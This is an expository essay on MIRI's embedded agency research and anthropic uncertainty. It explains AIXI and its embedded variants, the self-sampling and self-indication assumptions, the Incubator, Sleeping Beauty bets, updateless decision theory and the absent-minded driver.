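# MIRI's embedded agency agenda and anthropic uncertainty

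## What embedded agency is and where anthropic questions enter it

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they reason about and act on. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a person, a robot, or a program that trades shares. Most of the mathematics of rational choice treats the agent as separate from its environment, with only actions and observations passing between them. But a real robot's processor obeys the same physics as the floor under its wheels, its memory is too small to hold a full description of the universe, and its manufacturer may have built a second robot from the same plans.

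The second robot introduces anthropic reasoning, an older subject concerned with what one's own existence and position in the world are evidence for. If the two robots have the same program and the same memories, each could know the complete layout of the world, including where both robots stand, and still not know which one it is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, and they disagree about how to assign probabilities to the possibilities.

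*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the open problems of the field. Demski and Garrabrant wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, and it grew out of a series of web posts from 2018. They hope the work will help future developers understand their AI systems, but they present it mainly as an intellectual puzzle.

### Alexei and Emmy

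The survey opens with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only on his screen and affects it only through his controller, so to him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game would do with a given sequence of presses. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is not in the game.

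Emmy lives in the world she is trying to affect. She has no function to feed inputs into, and her own action is a fact about that world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same matter as everything else, so she can rebuild herself and other things can damage her.

Without the function, an agent can choose the worse of two options. Suppose Emmy, a program that searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant show that she can end up with the $5. She finds a proof that taking the $10 would bring her nothing, so she takes the $5. Because she does not take the $10, any statement that begins "if she takes the $10" is true in ordinary logic, including the one she proved. The reasoning is circular but valid, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that a long enough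 search finds such a proof.

Alexei has an exact mathematical counterpart called AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI rests on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that could be producing the data and discards those whose output contradicts the data so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. It then predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. AIXI adds actions and rewards, so each program now takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. For each available action, AIXI calculates the expected total reward up to some final step, averaging over the remaining programs and assuming that it will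 also choose as well as possible at each later step. It takes the action with the highest expected total, observes the result, and repeats the calculation.

Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because Emmy meets almost none of the assumptions in its definition, not because no computer can run it. AIXI needs fixed channels for its actions and observations. It must hold every hypothesis at once, so it is far larger than any world it could encounter. It also cannot appear in its own hypotheses, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point to one more assumption, that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's rule for choosing actions, whereas a falling brick can overwrite Emmy's.

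The most direct attempt to repair AIXI treats the agent's actions and observations as one sequence and predicts all of it by Solomonoff's method. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this version can fail even in a very simple environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. If an adversary picks the actions, the probability assigned to the correct stream of observations falls to zero. They do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause this failure, but they show that a standard rescaling of the probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments.

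A more robust repair uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and randomizes its answer when a definite one would create a paradox. An AIXI-like agent with access to this oracle can include agents of its own kind among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same oracle to define agents that predict their own next action as well as their next observation, and whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. These repairs let an agent include itself in its model of the world, but the agents still have unlimited computing power, so the repairs don't address the problem that Emmy is smaller than the world she has to model.

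### Where the copies come in

Demski and Garrabrant divide their subject into four areas, which they regard as aspects of a single problem. Decision theory is about how to choose the best action when the world is no longer a function of what the agent does. Embedded world-models is about how to make good models of a world that contains the agent and is larger than it. Robust delegation is about how an agent can build, or grow into, a more intelligent successor that still serves the original goals. Subsystem alignment is about how to keep an agent's parts from working against one another.

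Much of this reorganizes an earlier MIRI agenda. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked what should replace Solomonoff induction when the learner is part of its environment and is computed by it, a problem known as naturalized induction. They also asked how an agent should play against a perfect copy of itself.

Anthropic questions appear in two of the four areas. The list of problems under world-models ends with "anthropic reasoning", which the paper describes as reasoning about how many copies of oneself exist. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of that part, also lists it, directly after naturalized induction. The suggested remedy for naturalized induction is a bridge hypothesis, a guess about which physical events in the modelled world are one's own observations. The open problems under decision theory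 include environments that contain several copies of the agent. One question is whether one of two Emmys with the same code and the same experiences should act as if she were controlling both.

The introduction connects the two entries by remarking that any world sufficiently larger than the agent might contain other copies of it, and that these copies would destroy the well-defined input and output channels that AIXI relies on. Demski and Garrabrant do not explain why, but Alexei and Emmy illustrate the reason. Alexei's input is whatever appears on his screen. If two Emmys receive the same camera image, however, "what I see" refers to two places in the world, and "what I do" happens in both.

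Beyond this, the paper mentions "anthropics" and "anthropic decision theory" only once each, in passing. It raises the anthropic problem in a few sentences but doesn't develop or solve it. It doesn't work through an example or compare rules for assigning the probabilities, so both have to come from philosophy.

### The Incubator

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a thought experiment simple enough that the probabilities can be calculated. In an otherwise empty world, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine makes one room with a black-bearded man inside. If it lands heads, the machine makes two rooms, one with a black-bearded man and the other with a white-bearded man. The rooms are dark, so nobody can see his own beard, and everybody knows the set-up. You find yourself in one of the rooms. How probable is it that the coin landed tails? Then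 the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. How probable is tails now?

The answer cannot be 1/2 both times, even though the coin is fair. The beard could only be white or black, and a white one would have proved heads, so a black one must make heads less likely, and tails more likely, than they were in the dark.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) keeps each world's prior probability and divides it evenly among the observers in that world whom you might be. The single man in the tails world gets all of its 1/2, while the black-bearded and white-bearded men in the heads world get 1/4 each. Learning that your beard is black rules out the white-bearded man, which leaves 1/2 for tails and 1/4 for heads. The probability of tails is now (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3.

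The self-indication assumption (SIA) also weights each world by the number of observers in it who might be you. Tails gets a weight of 1/2 × 1 and heads gets 1/2 × 2, so tails starts at a probability of 1/3, as does each of the three possible men. Learning that you have a black beard again rules out one of the men and leaves the other two equally likely, which raises tails to 1/2.

| Rule | Tails, black beard | Heads, black beard | Heads, white beard | Tails in the dark | Tails after seeing a black beard |
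|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Both rules give uncomfortable results as the numbers grow. If heads creates N men, one with a black beard and the rest with white ones, SIA gives tails a probability of 1/(N + 1) in the dark. With a million men, you would be a million to one sure that a fair coin had landed heads, on no evidence except that you exist. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem, after a philosopher who favors a theory merely because it implies that more people exist. SSA keeps tails at 1/2 in the dark but raises it to N/(N + 1) once you see that you have a black beard, so with a million men you would be just as sure of tails.

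Another difficulty with SSA is deciding whom to count. As usually stated, SSA has you reason as if you were randomly drawn from a "reference class" of observers, and the 2/3 figure depends on including men with white beards in that class. If the class includes only black-bearded men, each world contains exactly one member, so SSA gives 1/2 with the lights on. SIA gives 1/2 with either class.

The dispute is still open. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, restate both difficulties and propose a rule that multiplies the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability that a random draw from all observers would pick that person. In the Incubator the rule agrees with SSA. A man with your memories and a black beard is equally likely to exist whether the coin lands heads or tails, but the draw picks him with certainty on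 tails and half the time on heads, so the probability of tails is again 2/3. They argue that the choice of reference class does no harm if the class is large enough for the question, and they leave the formal theory of such classes for later. Bostrom rejects SIA. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defends it, arguing that every other view must accept the doomsday argument. That argument infers from our place in the sequence of human births that fewer people are still to come than we would otherwise expect.

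### Choosing alongside a twin

The Incubator has not so far required anyone to make a choice. The standard test case for choices that involve copies is the twin prisoner's dilemma. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) places an agent and a psychological twin in separate rooms, where each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way, and neither can affect the other.

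Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × p and defecting is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. The agent's act cannot change p, so defecting is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Both twins reason this way, so each leaves with $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. If the agent cooperates, its twin almost certainly does too, so the agent can expect about $1,000,000 from cooperating and about $1,000 from defecting. EDT still recommends cooperating when the twin is an imperfect match. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who makes the same choice only 98% of the time; at these stakes, an evidential reasoner would expect $980,000 from cooperating and $21,000 from defecting.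 Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperate with their twins on evidential grounds because they use a single model to predict themselves and others.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every possible observation. Wei Dai introduced the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treats the world as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm, perhaps in several places. Given an input, the algorithm finds every place where the world calls it with that input and picks the output that gives the best result for the whole run. In the dilemma, the world calls the algorithm twice with the same input, both calls return the same output, and "cooperate" is the better output.

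Choosing a policy is not enough to get this result. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes, one twin's policy has no physical effect on the other's, so the agent must also treat its twin's choice as a logical consequence of its own. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of these logical links. Combining UDT with uncertainty about logic is a separate open problem, called logical updatelessness.

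EDT and UDT agree about the twin, but they differ when an observation comes before the choice, as in a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is low, she loses nothing by showing it, so an agent who updates on the card will show it. But Bob understands how she reasons, so whenever she hides a card, he will know that it is high and she will lose $1. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows the card, Bob stays at p = 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. A UDT agent follows this policy even after seeing that the card is low.

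### What to believe, or what to do

An agent that may have copies can treat its position as a question of what to believe. It then needs a probability for each copy it might be, in each world it might be in, before it can evaluate any action. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) are rival ways to assign these probabilities. The agenda lists anthropic reasoning under world-models, which fits this approach.

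Alternatively, the agent can ask only what to do. Dai's algorithm never explicitly updates its probabilities on its observations, and it does not need to know which of its instances is running, since it chooses for all of them. *Another attempt to explain UDT* summarizes this as "You're all your copies at once." Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* applies the approach to anthropic problems, and he describes the result as simply the anthropic version of UDT. In the dark room of the Incubator, a man who follows UDT decides which bets on tails to accept, rather than whether the probability of tails is 1/2, 1/3 or some other figure. He knows that on heads a second man will accept the same bets, and his answer depends on whether he cares about that man's money.

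## Self-location as a problem of learning about the world

A robot that knew every law of physics and the position of every particle still couldn't predict the next image from its camera unless it knew which camera was its own. This is the strongest argument for treating self-location as part of learning. An agent tests its theories against its observations, but a physical theory describes fields and particles, not pixels. To predict its observations, the agent must add a claim about where in the physical world they arise. That claim is true or false, evidence can count for or against it, and the agent needs a probability for it as much as for the rest of the theory. In the Incubator thought experiment, a man in the dark must weigh three possible positions to predict the color of his own beard, whether or not anyone offers him a bet.

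### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* begins with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees rows of four colored fields and has to predict the next row. The rows so far are CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid whose tiles are black, white or gray and change by fixed rules. It can sense only the tiles directly below it, to its left, above it and to its right, so it takes the four fields in each row to come from those tiles.

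Two explanations fit the data. In one, the colors translate simply, with cyan meaning black, yellow meaning white and magenta meaning gray, but the rules for how the tiles change need several exceptions. In the other, the tiles follow one short rule, that neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, but the translation needs an exception because a gray tile above Cai looks cyan instead of magenta. The explanations predict different later observations. The translation from tiles to colors is the bridge hypothesis, and Cai can simplify the physics by complicating the bridge. If complicated bridges carried no penalty, Cai could hypothesize that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some experience. If Cai insists on the simplest bridge, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states. The designers can't solve this by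 hard-coding one bridge, because they are not certain how Cai's perceptions arise from its hardware, and the hardware may change.

Cai's belief that it is the middle tile is also part of the bridge. Anthropics is accordingly one of the subproblems of naturalized induction.

Nobody has yet stated naturalized induction as exactly as Solomonoff stated ordinary prediction. Solomonoff's problem includes a list of programs, a preference for short ones, and a score, which is a logarithmic penalty on the probabilities given to each bit. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks what should replace each of these once the predictor is inside the world.

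- **Which worlds?** Most programs do not contain the predictor, so it would be strange to test it on them, but nobody has a good definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The set must also include the real world, whose physics may still surprise us.
- **What score?** An embedded predictor can build a new sensor or make its surroundings easier to predict, and it is unclear whether it should get credit for that.
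- **What prior?** The prior should favor simple worlds, but simplicity is hard to define for "possible realities" that may not be programs at all.

Soares expects good answers to shed light on how a reasoner's existence should affect its beliefs.

Limiting Solomonoff induction to make it practical does not solve the problem. Suppose an inductor considers only programs up to some length that run for at most 1,000 steps between observations. Running these programs takes the inductor more than 1,000 steps. Any program that simulates a world containing the inductor must also compute the inductor, so it too needs more than 1,000 steps and is excluded. As Soares points out, the inductor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence. Raising the limit does not help, because the inductor's own running time rises with it.

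### The Incubator with a reflective oracle

A reflective oracle lets AIXI appear among its own hypotheses, because an AIXI that uses the oracle is itself one of the programs the oracle can answer questions about. The agent queries the oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and that program may also consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. For example, a program could query whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would then be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the rule allows a random answer.

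The prior of an AIXI with a reflective oracle also determines what it believes about its own position. Suppose the shortest program for the Incubator is n bits long. One more bit records how the coin landed. If it landed tails, the hypothesis is complete, because only one man could be receiving the agent's observations. If it landed heads, the program needs another bit to specify which of the two men is receiving them. The three hypotheses have lengths n + 1, n + 2 and n + 2, so their weights are 50, 25 and 25 percent. The agent therefore assigns tails a probability of 1/2 in the dark and 2/3 after seeing a black beard, as under SSA.

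If a world contains 1,024 copies of the agent, picking one out takes ten bits, so each hypothesis "I am that copy" gets 1/1,024 of the world's weight. There are 1,024 such hypotheses, so the world's total does not change, and the agent has no reason to favor crowded worlds. The agent also counts only places that receive exactly its own observations, and if it has a long and detailed memory, there is usually only one. The doomsday argument is still valid for this agent, but its detailed evidence about the chances of extinction would soon outweigh the argument.

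In another of Bostrom's cases against SSA, a serpent tells Eve that if she conceives, she will have billions of descendants. The serpent argues that she will almost certainly not conceive, because it would be an astonishing coincidence to be one of the first two people among billions. The oracle-using agent avoids this mistake. If Eve already knows that she is Eve, the description of her place in the world has the same length whether or not billions come after her. Suppose she is equally likely to be fertile or infertile, sex is worth 1 to her, and billions of miserable descendants are worth −10. The expected value of sex is then 1 − 10/2 = −4, so she abstains.

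### Two departures from SSA

SSA divides a world's probability evenly among the candidates, but this prior gives more to places that are simpler to describe. A place that takes ten fewer bits to describe gets 1,024 times the weight, even if the observers in both places see the same things. One advantage is that the prior can handle infinitely many copies. An even split among them is impossible, but weights that halve from each copy to the next add up to 1. The prior also gives almost no weight to some absurd candidates, such as the scratches on a rock, which match your observations only under a contrived translation that takes a huge number of bits to write down.

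It is hard to see, though, why you should expect to be in a room just because it is easy to describe. Suppose two people wake in rooms that look identical, and one room takes one bit more to describe than the other. Each person gives probability 2/3 to being in the simpler room. Each therefore accepts a bet that wins $3 in the simpler room and loses $5 in the other, for an expected gain of about 33 cents (2/3 × $3 − 1/3 × $5). But one of them is in each room, so together they lose $2 every time.

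The other departure arises when the agent's choice affects how many copies there are. Suppose pressing a button creates a million people who cannot tell themselves apart from the person who first pressed it. Anyone who presses the button gains 1. The original loses 10 if the copies are created, and each copy loses 10 whatever it does. Pressing is then the better choice for anyone who thinks they have less than a 1/10 chance of being the original.

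If the agent's program presses the button, there are a million copies. If the copies' places and the original's are all equally easy to describe, the agent has about one chance in a million of being the original, so it is right to press. If the program refrains, describing a world with copies takes extra bits to override the original's choice at that one point. If the override takes 30 bits, the million copies together get about a thousandth of the original's weight, so the agent is nearly certain that it is the original and is right to refrain. Both choices are self-consistent, and the oracle determines which one the agent makes. The argument for refraining is open to doubt, because AIXI's prior may not penalize departures from the agent's own choices in this way.

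### Sleeping Beauty and the sure loss

An agent with SSA-like beliefs also faces a well-known objection. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and experimenters toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with a drug in between that erases her memory of the first waking. The problem is to find the probability of heads when she wakes. If each waking counts as an observer, SSA gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the tails wakings, while SIA gives 1/3 to each of the three. Philosophers call those who answer 1/2 halfers and those who answer 1/3 thirders.

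In *Beauty and the Bets*, Hitchcock (2004) argued for 1/3 with a series of bets that guarantees a loss for a halfer. The bookmaker sleeps and wakes on the same schedule as Beauty, so he never knows anything she doesn't. He offers her one bet on Sunday and another at every waking. With a few cents added to make each bet attractive, the payments are as follows.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
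| Sunday | −$14.80 | +$15.10 |
| Monday waking | +$10.10 | −$9.90 |
| Tuesday waking | no waking | −$9.90 |
| Total | −$4.70 | −$4.70 |

On Sunday the first bet has an expected value of 15 cents, so Beauty takes it. When she wakes, a halfer who follows CDT treats her choice at any other waking as fixed, so she evaluates only the current bet. Its expected value is 1/2 × $10.10 − 1/2 × $9.90, or 10 cents. She accepts it every time and loses a total of $4.70 however the coin lands. A thirder would refuse the waking bet because its expected value is about −$3.23.

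A halfer who follows EDT also refuses, because accepting now means accepting at the other waking too, which raises the loss on tails to $19.80. But switching to EDT does not always prevent a sure loss. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructed a variant in which both halfers and thirders who follow EDT accept one. The betting arguments also assume a particular strategy for Beauty. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025), which defends 1/3, observes that the earlier literature uniformly has her maximize expected value.

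AIXI with a reflective oracle chooses by causal consequences and has roughly a halfer's beliefs, so it seems vulnerable to a Dutch book in the Sleeping Beauty problem. But it is defined to have a complete record of its past observations, so it can't have amnesia. The environment can simulate amnesia by starting a fresh agent with the same goals and the edited memory, then paying the original whatever the new agent earns. Without that payment, the original would not care what happened after the erasure, because it values only rewards it receives itself. If the coin lands tails, the two wakings become two agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other agent does, accepting the waking bet is worth 10 cents more in expectation than refusing, so both accept.

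If the bookmaker offers the waking bets only to someone who has taken the Sunday bet, the agent foresees the loss and declines the Sunday bet. If the waking bets will be offered anyway, the agent knows that it will accept them, gaining $10.10 on heads or losing $19.80 on tails, for an expected loss of $4.85. Taking the Sunday bet as well turns this into a certain loss of $4.70, which is better, so the agent takes every bet.

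The agent's exact beliefs are also uncertain here. A program that reproduces Tuesday's observations may need extra bits to account for the erased memory. The weights might then be closer to 49 percent for heads, 49 percent for the Monday waking on tails and 2 percent for the Tuesday waking. Heads would still be close to 1/2, so the bookmaker would only have to make the bets slightly more attractive.

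### The choice of programming language

All these results assume that the shortest program first describes a world and then picks out a place in it. No theorem guarantees this, and a small change in the programming language can change the answer. Suppose the language requires a one-bit room number even when there is only one room. Describing the man in the tails world then takes the extra bit too. All three hypotheses now have length n + 2 and get probability 1/3 each, so one bit of notation has changed the answer from SSA's to SIA's.

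In ordinary prediction the language matters much less, because changing it alters the length of every program by at most a fixed number of bits, and the data eventually outweigh the difference. In the dark room no data distinguish the men, so the difference remains. The weights are even harder to find in realistic cases, because one would need the shortest procedure for extracting one observer's experiences from a whole universe. That procedure might use a room number, a position in space or a large sign nearby, and nobody knows how to find out which. The prior gives the agent definite probabilities for its location, but there is little reason to think they are right.

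### Embedded versions of AIXI in 2025

More recent work has improved the way these agents model themselves, but it barely addresses which copy an agent is. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the reflective-oracle approach, partly because a computer can approximate a suitable oracle more closely the longer it runs. Their own theorems concern one agent learning about its environment, and their paper does not cover UDT or other larger departures from AIXI.

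Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, adds a reflective oracle to an agent that predicts its own actions along with its observations. Such an agent can learn that its actions sometimes go wrong. Suppose a robot is cleaning up a nuclear site, and radiation in one room flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back, planning to behave properly this time, whereas Wyeth's agent can learn that it misbehaves there. Wyeth's agent plans only one step ahead and doesn't assume that it will control its later actions. It may decline to swim to a better island, even though it swims well, because it isn't sure that it would swim once in the water.

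Wyeth tried to prove that the agent chooses almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing the same way. A note marks the theorem as "currently broken" because the proof can underestimate the value of actions the agent would not take. Wyeth expects that learning from its own actions will matter when the agent plays games against copies with the same source code, but writes, "I haven't studied this yet."

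Meulemans and colleagues do consider copies. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description applies to both. They proved that, under a prior favoring simple universes, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment, including any other agents there. Their agents can therefore predict a twin's move from their own. But they treat the twin as another player in the game, and the agent never considers that it might be the twin, so the Incubator's question doesn't come up.

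### Searching the world for one's own program

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI when Filan interviewed her in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, wants to do without bridge hypotheses because she thinks they make absurd theories look simple. If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, every pixel goes black. An AI whose hypotheses are about its own pixels needs only a few extra bits to suppose that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black. The laws of physics don't single out that camera, so a physicist would dismiss the idea.

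In Kosoy's alternative, a hypothesis describes the world from outside, and the agent searches that world for places where its own source code is running. If the code is running with a red room as its input, the agent should expect to see a red room. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives a test for whether a world runs a program. Suppose the agent will raise either its left or its right hand on seeing a red room. If the physical world would look different depending on which hand the program chooses, the world runs the program on that input. If the world would look the same either way, there is no reason to think it does. For the test to work, the agent must represent its uncertainty about the program's output with a set of probability distributions, because with a single distribution nearly every program would count as running all the time.

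The number of copies does not matter on this theory. A world either runs the program on a given input or it doesn't, so 80 copies count no more than one. Kosoy explained to Filan that copies are hard to count. Two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies of an AI. But if someone moves them into the same room, then replaces them with a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, there is no clear point at which two copies become one. In the Incubator, the machine makes a black-bearded man whether the coin lands heads or tails, so seeing a black beard rules out neither result, and the second man gives heads no extra weight.

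Kosoy thinks the strongest objection to the theory is its monotonicity principle, roughly that running more computations can never make a world worse. A selfish agent that follows this principle must regard death as the worst possible outcome and can never object to extra copies of itself, however miserable their lives. Most people can imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy knows of no solution that avoids "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

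The theory is also updateless, so a man in the dark room would have a rule for what to do if he sees a black beard, but he would not assign probabilities to which of the possible men he is.

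## Self-location as a problem of choosing for every copy at once

Sleeping Beauty can avoid a sure loss to the bookmaker without working out the probability that it is Monday. On Sunday she knows everything about the experiment except how the coin will land. She can see that taking every bet guarantees a loss, while taking only the Sunday bet gains a little on average. If she picks the better plan on Sunday and keeps to it, she has nothing to decide when she wakes.

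The best reason to treat self-location as a matter of choice is that Beauty's plan does not depend on what she should believe when she wakes, which is where halfers and thirders disagree. Both sides agree on what she needs to know to compare plans: that the coin is fair, how often she will wake on each result, and that she will choose the same way at wakings she cannot tell apart.

### Plans that cover many worlds

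In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai extended this reasoning beyond exact copies and a single known world. If another program always returns the same output as the agent's, the agent's choice determines both outputs. An agent that is unsure which world it lives in can list the programs its world might be, give each a weight, and choose the output that does best across the weighted list.

Such an agent never updates its weights, but it still uses evidence. Suppose balls are drawn without replacement from an urn holding five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and its answer is scored with a logarithmic rule. The best plan is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball is drawn the agent states 4/9, as it would by ordinary updating.

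Planning and updating lead to different choices when a choice in one world affects another. In the counterfactual mugging problem, Omega, a being that reliably predicts people, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, but before the toss, a plan to pay is worth $4,950 on average.

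A case adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky produces the same conflict with copies. A machine makes a million copies of you and tosses a coin that lands heads one time in a thousand. On heads, it puts every copy in a green room. On tails, it puts one copy in a green room and the rest in red rooms. It then asks everyone in a green room how the coin landed, and destroys the world unless they all answer correctly.

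A coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses. Heads fills a million green rooms with your copies, and tails fills only one. Everyone in a green room answers as you do, and a correct answer saves the world. A rule of answering "tails" therefore saves it in 999 of a thousand tosses, and a rule of answering "heads" saves it in only one. Yet when you find yourself in a green room, SIA makes you about 99.9 percent sure of heads, as does SSA if you count all the copies. That may be a reasonable belief, but answering "heads" because of it counts the million copies twice, first as evidence for heads and then as people whose answers you control.

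### The price of a coupon

The value of a plan also depends on how much the copies care about one another. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) shows this with an example in which Beauty is offered a coupon at every waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she pays £x each time and gives all her winnings to one cause. On heads the cause loses x, and on tails it gains 2(1 − x), for an average of 1 − 3x/2. She should buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares instead about the average gain per waking, the plan is worth 1/2 − x, and she should stop at 50p, like a halfer. She can work out both prices without assigning a probability to today being Monday.

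In the Incubator, nobody exists beforehand to make the plan, but Armstrong argues that this should make no difference. If Beauty forgot everything before Monday, she would have no reason to pay to recover those memories before deciding about the coupon, so she should act as though an earlier self had made a plan.

Selfish copies are harder to handle. Suppose heads creates either Beauty or an otherwise identical Snow White, and tails creates both. A Beauty who cares only about her own body should pay up to £2/3, but one who would regard whichever woman exists on heads as herself should pay only up to £1/2. Armstrong suspects that selfishness is not a stable concept.

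The reference class problem also returns. If Beauty averages over everyone she cares about, including ten people outside the experiment, her limit rises from 50p to about 65p, and it approaches 67p as the number of outsiders grows. Similarly, SSA's probabilities move towards SIA's as the reference class grows.

Armstrong also covers agents that are similar but not identical. Such agents look for a "self-confirming linking", a restriction on their joint choices that comes true if both believe it. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, so their belief comes true. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because it leads both to defect. But agents that differ may disagree about who should get most of the gains from cooperating, and Armstrong's theory is incomplete without an agreed way to divide them.

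Planning has one clear technical advantage over SIA, which breaks down when the expected number of observers is infinite. An agent can still rank its plans in that case if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. The dispute between halfers and thirders remains as a question about what Beauty wants, and she can't price a bet on the coin until she answers it.

### The absent-minded driver

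An agent that does assign probabilities to its location can still follow the best plan if it pairs those probabilities with the right decision theory. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proved a theorem about an agent without memory, which sees only its current observation and may face the same observation several times. The agent's policy gives the chance of each act in response to each observation. Taylor showed that if a policy is best in advance, an agent using CDT with SIA will never expect to gain by departing from it.

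To see why, take any policy and shift a tiny probability ε from act b to act a in response to one observation. Two departures in the same run are so rare that only single departures matter. The average result therefore changes by about

ε × the sum, over all places with that observation, of N × (value of a there − value of b there),

where N is the number of times the agent expects to be at that place, and the values assume that it follows the old policy everywhere else. SIA weights the places in proportion to N, and CDT compares acts while holding everything else fixed. If CDT with SIA favors a over b, the sum is positive, so a small shift would have improved the policy and it was not the best one.

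In the green room, this agent has no reason to depart from the rule of answering "tails". If the other copies answer "tails", the world is lost on heads whatever this copy does, and on tails this copy's answer determines the outcome.

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proved a similar result in 1997, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* In their example, an absent-minded driver is on a road with two exits that look alike and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and never leaving is worth 1. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit gets 4p(1 − p) + p² on average. This average is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

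On this plan the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so under SIA the probabilities of being at each are 3/5 and 2/5. Leaving now has an expected payoff of 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing yields 1 at the second exit and an average of 2 at the first, assuming the driver follows the plan at the second. Its expected payoff is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, the same as for leaving, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

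Under SSA, the driver assigns a probability to each possible trip, then divides it evenly among the exits that trip reaches. One third of trips end at the first exit and the other two thirds reach both, so the driver's probability of being at the first exit is 2/3 and of being at the second is 1/3. Leaving then has an expected payoff of 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so a driver who follows CDT continues more often than planned.

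Caspar Oesterheld found that EDT needs SSA instead. Under EDT, the driver supposes that p is the chance of continuing at both exits. If a trip reaches both exits, SSA splits its probability equally between them. Both halves end with the same payoff, so adding them restores the trip's original probability, and the driver maximizes 4p(1 − p) + p², as when planning in advance. With SIA, trips that reach both exits would count double. The table shows the chance of continuing that each kind of driver chooses.

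| Decision theory | Rule for beliefs | Chance of continuing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | SIA | 0.67 | 1.333 |
| CDT | SSA | 0.74 | 1.316 |
| EDT | SSA | 0.67 | 1.333 |
| EDT | SIA | 0.53 | 1.275 |

Oesterheld's general result requires a reference class that contains only copies with the same observation. In the green room, that class leaves the probability of heads at one in a thousand, and EDT recommends "tails".

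### Whether the decision theory picks the anthropic rule

Demski (2019) concluded in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that the correct anthropic rule depends on one's decision theory. CDT goes with SIA and EDT with SSA, and both pairs behave like UDT.

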